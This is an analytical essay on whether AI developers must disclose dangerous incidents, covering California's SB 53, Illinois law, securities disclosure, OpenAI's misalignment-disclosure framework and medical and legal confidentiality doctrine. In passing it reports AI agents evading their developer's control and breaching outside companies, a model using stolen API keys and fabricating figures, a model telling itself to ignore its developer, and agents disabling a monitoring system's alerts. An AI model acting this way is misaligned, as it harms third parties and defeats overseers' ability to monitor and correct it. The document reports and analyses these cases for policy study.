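The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. The breach took place during an evaluation meant to measure skill at cyberattacks inside a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody had designed the evaluation to make a model deceive its developer or attack a real company.

The last element is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena think that a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. One could answer that the event only has to demonstrate an increase in *risk*, and that these agents did two of the three things on the list by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading their developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale, and the statute doesn't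 give a baseline for measuring the increase, so a careful lawyer could advise OpenAI either way.

A developer often cannot tell whether an event demonstrates greater risk until someone investigates it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safeguards. Their proposal would produce many more reports, some of them trivial. They accept this because the reports are short, and the proposal would give developers more time to report events that do not need an urgent response.

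### Who may see a report once the state has it

The form is short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York asks for the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. Neither state specifically asks whom the incident affected or whether anyone has told them.

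SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public by exempting them from the state's public records law, on the ground that they could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. The Office and the Attorney General may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after seriously considering trade secrets and security.

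The affected organisation is not on that list. If OpenAI had treated the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal as a critical safety incident and reported it to California within 15 days of finding out in August, the report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento. SB 53 would not have required that office to tell anyone in Australia. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies, for example when several of them use software with the same flaw. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about an incident but keeps the information confidential from the public, so an affected third party has to rely on the developer or the state choosing to warn it.

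California also requires large frontier developers to send the Office a summary, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only inside the company. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal use a developer must give. The Hugging Face breach grew out of internal testing, so officials might first see signs of another such breach in these summaries, if developers choose to include that information.

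From 2028, Illinois will require developers to undergo an annual audit by a firm with no financial interest in them, and to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. An auditor could find incidents that a developer misclassified or overlooked, though perhaps not until a year later.

### Staff who report a danger

California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who think their company should have reported something. It forbids frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain staff from reporting a danger, and from retaliating against them when they do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

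A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except any director accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

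Its scope is narrow, however. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from the bill. The employee may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but the section does not mention journalists or the people at risk. An engineer who emailed Hugging Face to warn it about exposed login tokens could not rely on this section if OpenAI dismissed her for it. (California's general whistleblower law still applies to all employees who report violations of the Act.)

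The employees who told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki would also have had difficulty going to the Attorney General under SB 53. They would have needed to connect some posts on a disused hobby site with a risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, or to show that the company had broken the Act by staying silent. Illinois's law has stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential channels for employees with safety concerns.

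### Securities, data-breach and consumer law

Older laws not written for AI can also require disclosure. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) describes the main ones. A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are, including by concealing known weaknesses.

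Each of these rules protects somebody other than the typical victim of a runaway agent. The securities rule protects investors and does not bind a privately held developer. Breach-notification laws protect the people whose data leaked, but the duty to notify them falls on the breached company. If an agent copies customer records from another firm's server, that duty usually falls on the other firm, which cannot notify its customers until it notices the theft. Consumer law punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no investor or consumer lost anything, and no industry-specific rule applies.

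In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much securities law leads companies to disclose about AI risks. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had ever warned investors about that type of risk.

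In half of these cases (950), the company mentioned the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. It did so both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Google's owner, Alphabet, had warned investors about the sort of harm its chatbot did when it told a student to die, but not about changes to its search engine that cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

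The 67 per cent figure overstates how much companies disclose, because a filing counts as covering an incident even if it only warns that such a thing might happen. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies revised their filings to refer to the particular incident in about 1 per cent of cases, and they were the source of fewer than 2 per cent of incident reports. Chincholikar and Chawla, whom Allmendinger and colleagues cite, also studied filings made after AI incidents and found that companies rarely mention a specific incident.

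Two language models did most of the sorting, which could have introduced errors, but the main one agreed closely with a human on samples of incidents and filings. Even if a warning about any AI harm counts as covering every incident, 26 per cent of incidents still go unmentioned. A more serious limitation is that the databases contain only incidents that somebody made public, and companies presumably tell investors even less about those that nobody else has found.

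Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to the definition of materiality. A filing has to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to a third party appears only when it is likely to cost the company money. They suggest that public authorities could change this by holding companies to account for such harms, which would make the harms expensive for the companies. However, more disclosure would not necessarily be more informative. After the Commission issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to list hacking as a risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

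### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI promised, in a framework for disclosing misalignment, to report more than the law requires. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had previously disclosed misaligned behaviour in an "ad hoc" way and had often waited until it could put several cases into one report.

Investigators now assign each case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases go on a slower track with no fixed timetable. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that this track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track.

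So the cases that outsiders most need to hear about have no deadline. There are decent reasons to delay publication in such cases, because the facts take longer to establish and the affected organisation may need to repair a flaw before it becomes public. Neither reason justifies a delay in telling the organisation itself. Gulf News lists "potential third-party notification" among the factors that can put a case on the slower track, but the published targets cover only reports to the public. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation. A deadline of a few days for a private notice of that kind would fill most of the gap.

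Once an employee flags a case, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express, and technical staff decide whether to publish. An employee who disagrees can take the matter to senior leadership. That option would not have helped much with the wiki if Reuters is right that the leadership was keeping the matter quiet. OpenAI says the framework favours transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain. This is a better default than the one it applied in June, but nobody outside the company can check how it uses that discretion.

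The first six reports came out with the framework. In one case, a model that could not find some earnings figures searched public code for other people's exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use), used them without permission, and then invented the figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, telling itself to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, and the public learned of it about eleven months later. Reporting a similar incident might now take six or twelve business days.

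OpenAI also reported on 20 October that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that monitors them for misbehaviour while they were working on two internal coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The company listed no affected outsiders and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. This incident may fit SB 53's fourth category better than the Hugging Face breach does, because the agents directly undermined their developer's monitoring. They did so during ordinary work, so the exception for tests does not apply. Deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk would still have to be shown. It would be odd, though, if the law covered an incident with no reported effect outside OpenAI but not one in which a third party lost private data.

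Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents, but months after they happened, according to the Indian Express. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

SB 53 makes some promises legally binding. Every large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. A developer whose framework set a five-day deadline for warning third parties would be legally bound by it. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. OpenAI calls its misalignment framework voluntary, and missing a target in it would probably bring only criticism, unless a regulator could show that the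 promise had misled people.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour. In mid-September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found two relevant proposals before Congress, neither of which had become law. One would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would cover near misses, which the first three categories of SB 53 leave out. The other, in the Senate, focuses more on preventing harm than on reporting it. It would impose a duty of care and let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. OpenAI has said that it is working on its own proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the federal government.

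A federal law could strengthen the state laws or displace them. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws.

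## The view that confidences should be kept even when outsiders may be harmed

Defenders of the strict view argue that a duty to report dangers can stop people from revealing them in the first place. The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis made this case for medicine in *In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality* (2003) and at greater length in *A Defense of Unqualified Medical Confidentiality* (2006). Lawmakers who require reports assume instead that people are safer when anyone who knows of a danger has to disclose it.

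### The infected spouse

The 2006 article centres on a case that Kipnis adapted from a real one. It is 1991, when HIV infection is invariably fatal. Andrew and Wilma Long, a separated couple, have had the same doctor for about ten years. The doctor knows that Andrew has the virus and that Wilma is on her way back to reconcile with him. The doctor can ring her hotel and warn her, or keep Andrew's secret.

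Kipnis chose the case because nearly everything in it favours a warning. The doctor is certain that Andrew is infectious and has good reason to think that Wilma is not infected. Wilma is also the doctor's patient, and a warning would probably lead her to protect herself. Kipnis reasons that if doctors should keep quiet even here, they should presumably do so in almost every other case.

1. Doctors may not promise confidentiality and then break the promise. If they intend to report certain dangers, they must tell patients so in advance.
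2. Patients who know this will reveal such a danger only if they can accept that others will hear of it.
3. If a patient can accept that, the doctor can simply ask for permission to pass the information on, and a duty to report adds nothing.
4. If a patient cannot accept it, he will keep the danger to himself, and the doctor will have nothing to report.
5. Under a promise without exceptions, some of these reluctant patients would have confided. The doctor could then have persuaded some of them to take medication, give up a weapon, enter hospital or agree to some other protective measure.
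6. A duty to report therefore protects nobody whom the strict rule would leave unprotected, and it exposes some people whom the doctor could have helped.

So the protective purpose of reporting, Kipnis concludes, "is defeated by the practice of reporting".

Kipnis is asking which rule the profession should follow. As a single act, calling the hotel tonight looks plainly right, because Wilma will probably live if the doctor calls, and Andrew has already confided, so the call cannot stop him from doing so. But if doctors make a practice of such calls, the next man in Andrew's position will know about it before he decides what to say, or whether to take a test at all. Kipnis defends silence because he thinks it will save more people like Wilma, not because he ranks Andrew's privacy above her life.

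Under Step 1, it would be fraud for a doctor to seek the benefits of both rules by promising silence and breaking the promise in emergencies. The deception would also be hard to keep up, since Andrew would soon find out that someone had told his wife.

Whether the strict rule saves more people depends on how many patients a duty to report would deter from confiding, and on how often doctors can persuade those who confide to protect the person at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 patients each endanger one other person. Under a promise without exceptions, 90 of them confide, and doctors persuade 30 to protect the person at risk. Under a duty to report, every patient who still confides leads to a successful warning. The strict rule then protects more people only if the duty deters more than 60 of the 90 from confiding. Kipnis's argument depends on a strong deterrent effect and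 persuasive doctors, but his 2003 essay gives no figures for either.

Duncan and Newson (2006), in *Clinical Genetics and the Problem With Unqualified Confidentiality*, doubt that the deterrent is so strong. Under a reporting rule, a patient must either accept disclosure or go without treatment, and it is not clear that everyone would go without. Their example is Steve, who has an inherited form of bowel cancer and does not plan to tell his 16-year-old daughter, Kate. She has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the same mutation. If she knew of the risk, she could take a genetic test and, if it was positive, have annual screening. Disclosure could also help her younger brother and sister, so one patient who keeps coming to the clinic may protect several relatives.

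Duncan and Newson add that genetics clinics already promise only qualified confidentiality, and that this has not put patients off. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they also report that clinics very rarely break confidentiality to warn a relative. Patients may keep coming because they expect the clinic to stay silent. Edwards, in *Confidentiality and the Professions*, asks similar questions about people with gunshot wounds, whom doctors must report to the police, and about parents of battered children. He thinks the answers vary with circumstances and that common sense is a poor guide to them.

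### What engineers, partners and companies might stop doing

Berg (2006), in *A Qualified Defense of Legal Disclosure Requirements*, agrees with several of Kipnis's points but is not certain that Kipnis's argument extends beyond the case of the infected spouse. AI development is very different from that case, but it too has people who, like the patient who stays at home, will not come forward if they fear disclosure.

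An engineer who sees an agent posting messages where it should not can write a report, mention it to a colleague, or decide that it was probably nothing. If any written report may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, she has a reason to tell a colleague instead of writing one. The company then has no record that would let another team recognise the same behaviour later. Fewer written reports would also leave more managers unaware of such behaviour, as OpenAI's leaders were unaware of the agents' message board in July.

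A business that uses a developer's model might tell the developer that an agent had deleted its customers' files, on the condition that the developer told nobody else. If the developer had to publish the case, the business might repair the damage and say nothing. The developer, unaware of the flaw, would then leave it in place for its other customers.

Testing is open to the same problem. A developer often learns what a model can do only by paying people to test it, and if it must publish every alarming result, the easiest way to avoid publishing is to run fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues raised this worry, and California's SB 53 makes it more pressing because its deadline starts only when a developer "discovers" an incident, which is less likely if the developer does not look for one.

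After the Hugging Face breach, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, similarly warned that rules which discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz reports that Laseter's worst scenario is that companies hide vulnerabilities because they fear a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown.

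The fear of a shutdown has some basis. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. A developer that had just lost control of an agent would have to consider whether reporting the incident might prompt officials to use that authority.

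Laseter still wants as much rapid disclosure as possible, but he objects to rules that punish companies that disclose. Chris Parker, a colleague at Darden, compares AI incidents to product recalls, where a company may know of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Parker thinks recalls work when companies have an incentive to come forward and face credible consequences if they don't.

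Several proposals combine a duty to report with protection for those who comply. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends mandatory disclosure with clear triggers, along with liability protection or credit from regulators for companies that reveal near misses. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which deals with India, also proposes protecting the identities of organisations that report, because they fear retaliation and reputational damage. *Beyond Predictable Paths* accepts that worries about intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, but cites European aviation, where reporting is mandatory and reporters are protected from punishment.

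A duty to report may not achieve much by itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that few people comply with some mandatory reporting rules in other fields, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting may work better with safe harbours, which shield those who report from penalties. It also suggests requiring reports from developers and inviting them from users, who may notice failures that a developer has missed or would prefer not to record.

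None of these proposals amounts to the strict view. They would address the fear of reporting by making it safer, whereas Kipnis would remove the duty. Their argument that fear deters reporting also relies heavily on other industries, and Sidhu and colleagues find only limited work on how to support voluntary reporting of AI incidents. Protection can also weaken accountability. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that disclosure makes a company accountable only if those who receive it can impose consequences. If a report can never have consequences for a developer, it may inform the regulator without giving the developer much reason to change.

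### Whose secret the developer is keeping

Kipnis's case involves three people: Andrew, who poses the danger; the doctor, who learns of it; and Wilma, who is exposed to it. Kipnis's rule requires the doctor to keep the confidence, but it does not permit Andrew to hide the danger from Wilma. One of the best things the doctor can do under the rule is persuade Andrew to tell her. A developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's network is in Andrew's position, so anyone who applied Kipnis's rule to AI incidents would expect the developer to tell the hospital. The duty of confidentiality would fall on the people the developer had consulted first.

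Professionals cannot treat their own affairs as confidences either. According to *Confidentiality and its limits*, a chapter from a textbook on professional ethics, a law firm that wants to hide the tax authorities' claim on its property has no right to call the matter confidential. Kipnis draws a comparison with journalists who go to jail rather than obey a court order to name a source. Those journalists are protecting someone else, whereas a developer that defied a reporting law to hide its own agent's break-in would be protecting itself.

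Nor can a company easily rely on the other reasons for medical confidentiality. *Bioethics for clinicians* gives respect for the patient's autonomy at least as much importance as the practical benefits of secrecy. Edwards lists seven values behind professional confidentiality:

- privacy
- social standing
- economic advantage
- open communication
- willingness to seek help
- trust
- control over personal information

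Economic advantage most naturally fits a company's secrecy about its own affairs, and Edwards suggests that one might rank it below some of the others.

Kipnis's argument fits evaluators such as METR much better, with the developer as the patient and the evaluator as the doctor. Evaluators learn about the dangers of a developer's systems only because the developer gives them access. If METR warned an outside organisation without permission, it might protect that organisation, but developers might then refuse to work with METR. David Krueger's complaint that evaluators have to worry about losing access describes the same problem.

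Even so, a legislature can require developers to undergo audits, as Illinois will from 2028, whereas doctors cannot make patients seek treatment. A developer that must be audited cannot avoid the audit for fear that the auditor will report a danger, though it may still cooperate less. Kipnis limits his argument to adults who seek treatment by choice, and he excludes patients whom others have sent for an independent examination.

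His argument also gives some support to promises made to staff, partners and users, because each may have information that the developer would not otherwise get. But it supports only as much secrecy as they need to keep sharing that information. A company can usually tell a hospital that an agent got into the hospital's network without revealing an engineer's name, a partner's trade secrets or a user's conversations.

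Kipnis's argument does not directly support the remaining kind of secrecy, the company's secrecy about itself. A company's lawyer could still make a good case for it. She might say that a developer's knowledge, unlike Andrew's knowledge of his diagnosis, is spread among hundreds of people who each know a little, and someone has to encourage them to write it down, pass it on and pay for more tests. If the result is publicity and lawsuits, managers will encourage less of this. California is suing OpenAI partly on the strength of the company's own count of such failures, and another developer might conclude that it is wiser not to count. On this account, the company needs secrecy to find its own failures, and outsiders benefit because it can repair only the failures it finds.

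The reply has some force, especially for failures that harm only outsiders. A developer has its own reasons to investigate an agent that deletes the developer's code. It has less reason to look for one that has been filling up a stranger's website, so even a small penalty for looking could deter it. Regulators could require tests and logs, but they would find it hard to make developers look for problems beyond what the rules specify.

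The lawyer has shown that the company should be able to investigate without fear, but not that it should keep quiet about what it finds. Kipnis's doctor can protect Wilma without breaking Andrew's confidence by working on Andrew, who is the source of the danger. A developer can also protect outsiders without telling them while the danger is still inside its own systems, by shutting down the agent or repairing the flaw. But repairing Anthropic's model would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 machines that had installed it. Like Kate, the owners of those machines had no way of learning that they were at risk unless someone told them.

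The lawyer's reply is also a much stronger objection to publishing every incident than to notifying owners privately. Emailing the owners of 15 machines carries less risk of bad publicity, though one of them may still sue.

### Silence before a near-certain catastrophe

Suppose an evaluator who has promised confidentiality finds that a developer's agent has altered the software controlling a hospital chain's drug pumps. The pumps will almost certainly start giving lethal doses in the morning, and the developer refuses to warn anyone. A strict rule would require the evaluator to keep quiet, which most people would find monstrous.

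Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem. *In Defense of Exceptions to Confidentiality* (Stewart, 2003) describes a patient in Louisiana who had won more than $1 million in court before the judge overturned the verdict. He followed the judge, learned her morning routine and told Stewart that he planned to kill her and others after his retrial. He was missing appointments and not taking his medication, but Stewart could not have him committed because the danger came from rage rather than mental illness.

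Stewart hand-delivered a warning to the judge, and the FBI arrested the patient, who was armed. A jury failed to agree on a charge of attempted murder, and the man pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. He later sued Stewart and a psychologist for $10 million and lost. The affair lasted seven years. Stewart writes that he could not have lived with the deaths of the judge and nine lawyers for the sake of one patient's privacy.

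Kipnis responds to such cases by pointing out that the rule forbids only reporting, and that "all other paths are open". He also thinks that objectors confuse personal morality with professional ethics. Someone who opposes capital punishment should not become an executioner, and someone who cannot bear to keep a terrible secret should perhaps not become a doctor. If the profession reduces harm by keeping confidences, doctors who sometimes knowingly allow harm may feel guilty, but in his view they "are not guilty of anything".

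Stewart's case shows the limits of the first answer. He had consulted colleagues, treatment was failing and he had no power to detain the man, so he had few other options left. The evaluator could appeal to the developer's board or offer to help with a repair, but by morning those options would be gone too. A rule that allowed a report only as a last resort would probably deter fewer people from confiding than a general duty to report, because anyone willing to cooperate would have little to fear from it. Kipnis could reply that it would still deter the least cooperative people, who are often the most dangerous. That is possible, but they are also the people a doctor who keeps their confidence is least likely to persuade.

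The second answer depends on the claim that the strict rule reduces harm on balance, but a single very large loss can outweigh all the harm the rule prevents. An AI system used in thousands of hospitals could endanger far more people than the ten Stewart's patient threatened. If strict confidentiality among evaluators helped to prevent a thousand minor break-ins but allowed one mass poisoning, the rule would fail Kipnis's own test.

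His argument also requires a profession whose role can justify the silence. In the 2006 article he derives doctors' special duties partly from a bargain in which the public gives them a monopoly on medical care and relies on them to uphold certain values in return. AI developers and evaluators have made no comparable bargain. An evaluator who kept quiet about the pumps might at least argue that someone else had caused the danger, but the developer could not, because its own agent had altered the software.

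## The view that confidentiality gives way once the danger is serious enough

Courts in California, England and Canada have all adopted some version of the threshold view and rejected the strict one. They differ on how much danger is enough to override a confidence, and on whether the professional is then allowed or required to disclose it.

### The Tarasoff case

The most demanding of these rulings is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name Tatiana Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. Moore, with the agreement of two psychiatrists, asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained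 Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Apart from the killing itself, these are her parents' allegations. A lower court had dismissed their lawsuit, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether they could sue if the allegations were true. It held that they could sue the therapists but not the police. A therapist who concludes that a patient "presents a serious danger of violence to another", or who should conclude this by the profession's standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

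The law does not normally require anyone to control another person's behaviour or to warn the people that behaviour endangers. It makes exceptions for certain relationships, and the majority decided that the one between therapist and patient qualifies. Other courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that some unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives. The judges added that if a patient planned to assassinate the President, they would hardly excuse the therapist's silence just because such predictions are unreliable.

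The therapists' side also argued that potentially violent people would stop seeking treatment. The majority called this speculative. An earlier ruling had let courts compel some disclosures by therapists, and the judges saw no sign that it had harmed psychotherapy in California. They therefore treated the danger to the victim as a firmer basis for action than the damage to trust, whereas the argument for silence assumes the reverse. That was easier in this case than in most, because Moore had allegedly predicted the killing.

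Justice Clark dissented. He argued that patients need confidentiality to seek treatment, to speak openly, and to trust the therapist enough for the treatment to work. Many patients voice threats and very few carry them out. Therapists cannot tell which patients will, so if they can be sued for not warning, they will warn too often or lock up harmless people. Some patients who would have stayed peaceful with good treatment will become violent without it. Clark expected "a net increase in violence". Kipnis later made essentially the same argument for absolute confidentiality. Miller, in *The Ethics of Confidentiality*, also concludes that a professional rule works only if it has no exceptions.

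Clark had good evidence that psychiatrists predict too much violence. In one study he cited, psychiatrists had judged 989 people too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but a court decision led to their transfer to such hospitals anyway. Within a year, only seven had done or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back. Most were still in hospital, however, so the study is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved if released. Clark also cited a survey in which five of every seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who did not promise confidentiality. This is some evidence that patients would hold back, but it doesn't show that they would become more violent. The majority also had a fair answer to the concern about unreliable predictions, which is that a mistaken warning harms a patient much less than a mistaken detention does.

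Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the violence. He thought that holding them liable for what they *should* have predicted would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". His narrower rule would be too lenient on AI developers. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board, but apparently nobody concluded that the agents might attack another company. Under Mosk's rule a developer in that position would owe outsiders nothing, and it could avoid owing them anything by investigating little. The majority's rule avoids this problem, but it relies on professional standards for judging danger, and developers have hardly any such standards for judging what an agent will do next.

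### How much danger other rules require

An English court dealt with a more distant danger. A man known as W had killed five people and wounded two others while suffering from paranoid schizophrenia, and was living in a secure hospital. In 1987 his solicitors hired a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to write a report for a tribunal that could recommend his transfer or discharge. Egdell reported that W had a long-standing interest in making bombs, which W called fireworks, and that the hospital had not properly explored it. W withdrew his application, and his solicitors refused to pass the report on. When Egdell sent it to the hospital anyway and pressed for a copy to go to the Home Office, the government department that decided on W's release, W sued him.

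In *W v. Egdell* (1989), the Court of Appeal ruled against W. His barrister argued that only a "real, immediate and serious" risk could justify breaking the confidence, and nobody was about to release W. The court did not adopt this test. Lord Justice Bingham held that a psychiatrist may inform the responsible authorities if he fears that they will decide on a release without adequate information and "with a real risk of consequent danger to the public". W would probably have been transferred eventually, and later examinations would not have concentrated on the bombs. Bingham also rejected the argument that Egdell should have sent only the crucial paragraph, since nobody can evaluate an opinion without the facts behind it. But Egdell could not lawfully have sold the report to a newspaper. *Tarasoff and the duty to warn third parties* reduces the ruling to three conditions: disclosure must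 be necessary to protect the public interest, the risk must be "real rather than fanciful", and it must involve physical harm.

Canada's test is stricter, perhaps because it concerns secrets between lawyers and clients, which the law guards especially closely. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually cited as *Smith v. Jones*, that solicitor-client privilege gives way to an "imminent risk of serious bodily harm or death to an identifiable person or group". Courts must consider how serious, how clear and how imminent the danger is, and may weigh these factors differently in each case. A later Ontario ruling, reproduced in Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?*, treats an identifiable victim as part of what makes a risk clear. Renke, in a comment on the Supreme Court case also titled *Smith v. Jones*, admits to some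 discomfort with any such exception because it exposes the secrets clients most want to keep.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which states adapt for their own lawyers, allows a lawyer to reveal information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". According to the official comment in OBLIC's *Rule 1.6* (2019), which sets out Ohio's version, harm is reasonably certain if it is imminent or if there is "a present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. An older version of the rule required the harm to be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* gives the example of a poisonous spill that will eventually kill people, which a lawyer can reveal under the new rule but could not under the old one.

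Rules with similar thresholds can differ on whether a lawyer has a duty to disclose. Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* permit disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, while the North Dakota Courts require it under a threshold worded almost identically.

| Rule | Danger that justifies disclosure | May or must | Is possible harm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | "a serious danger of violence to another" | Must take reasonable care to protect the victim | Yes, if a competent therapist would judge the danger serious |
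| *W v. Egdell* | "a real risk of consequent danger to the public" | May | Yes, even if the harm is some way off |
| *Smith v. Jones* | "imminent risk of serious bodily harm or death" | Privilege gives way | Only if the risk is clear and, as a rule, imminent |
| Model Rule 1.6 | "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" | May, but must in North Dakota | Only if the threat is "present and substantial" |

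The lawyer in the spill example can be fairly sure that somebody will die without knowing who. In AI incidents, the developer often knows who is at risk but not whether any harm will follow, as when an agent has entered a particular hospital's network. *Egdell* deals with this uncertainty best, because it allows disclosure to an authority that can find out more.

All four rules were also written for cases of violence or physical injury. Stealing a customer database or vandalising a website would not meet any of them, so under these rules alone OpenAI could have kept quiet about the German wiki and probably about Hugging Face.

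English law on breach of confidence, which also covers commercial secrets, is broader. Koomen, in *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence*, traces the defence from an 1857 ruling that nobody can be bound to keep a fraud secret. Judges later extended it to other misconduct, and one suggested that it might cover a warning of "an impending chemical or other disaster, arising without misconduct", which would fit an AI accident well. But in a case brought by Distillers, another judge held that negligence by the owner of the secret was not enough. Koomen objects that a serious threat to public health may justify disclosure whatever the state of mind of those who caused it. An AI agent's break-in is more likely to result from carelessness than from crime, so this disagreement could decide the case of an engineer whose employer sued her for warning someone. She would also be safer writing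 to the affected organisation than to a newspaper, because the defence favours recipients with "a proper interest" in the information.

### Bok and De George on breaking a confidence

In her 1982 book *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok gives four reasons for keeping a confidence: people are entitled to some control over information about themselves, relationships depend on being able to share secrets, a promise of silence creates an obligation, and society benefits when people can safely consult professionals. Bok thinks these reasons are strong but not absolute. People's control over their own secrets does not extend to plans to injure someone else, and a promise to conceal such plans does not bind in the way an ordinary promise does. The social benefit of professional secrecy does not justify using it to shield serious harm to innocent people.

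Bok's first two reasons concern individual people and their relationships, so they give little support to a company's secrecy about its own failures. Her other two can justify protecting partners and staff, but they rarely require keeping an incident secret from the organisation that an agent has broken into.

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, asks instead what an employee should do when her company is endangering the public. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, he argues that she *may* report the danger outside the firm if three conditions hold:

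1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the firm, going as far as the board if necessary.

She *must* report it only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
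5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk she takes.

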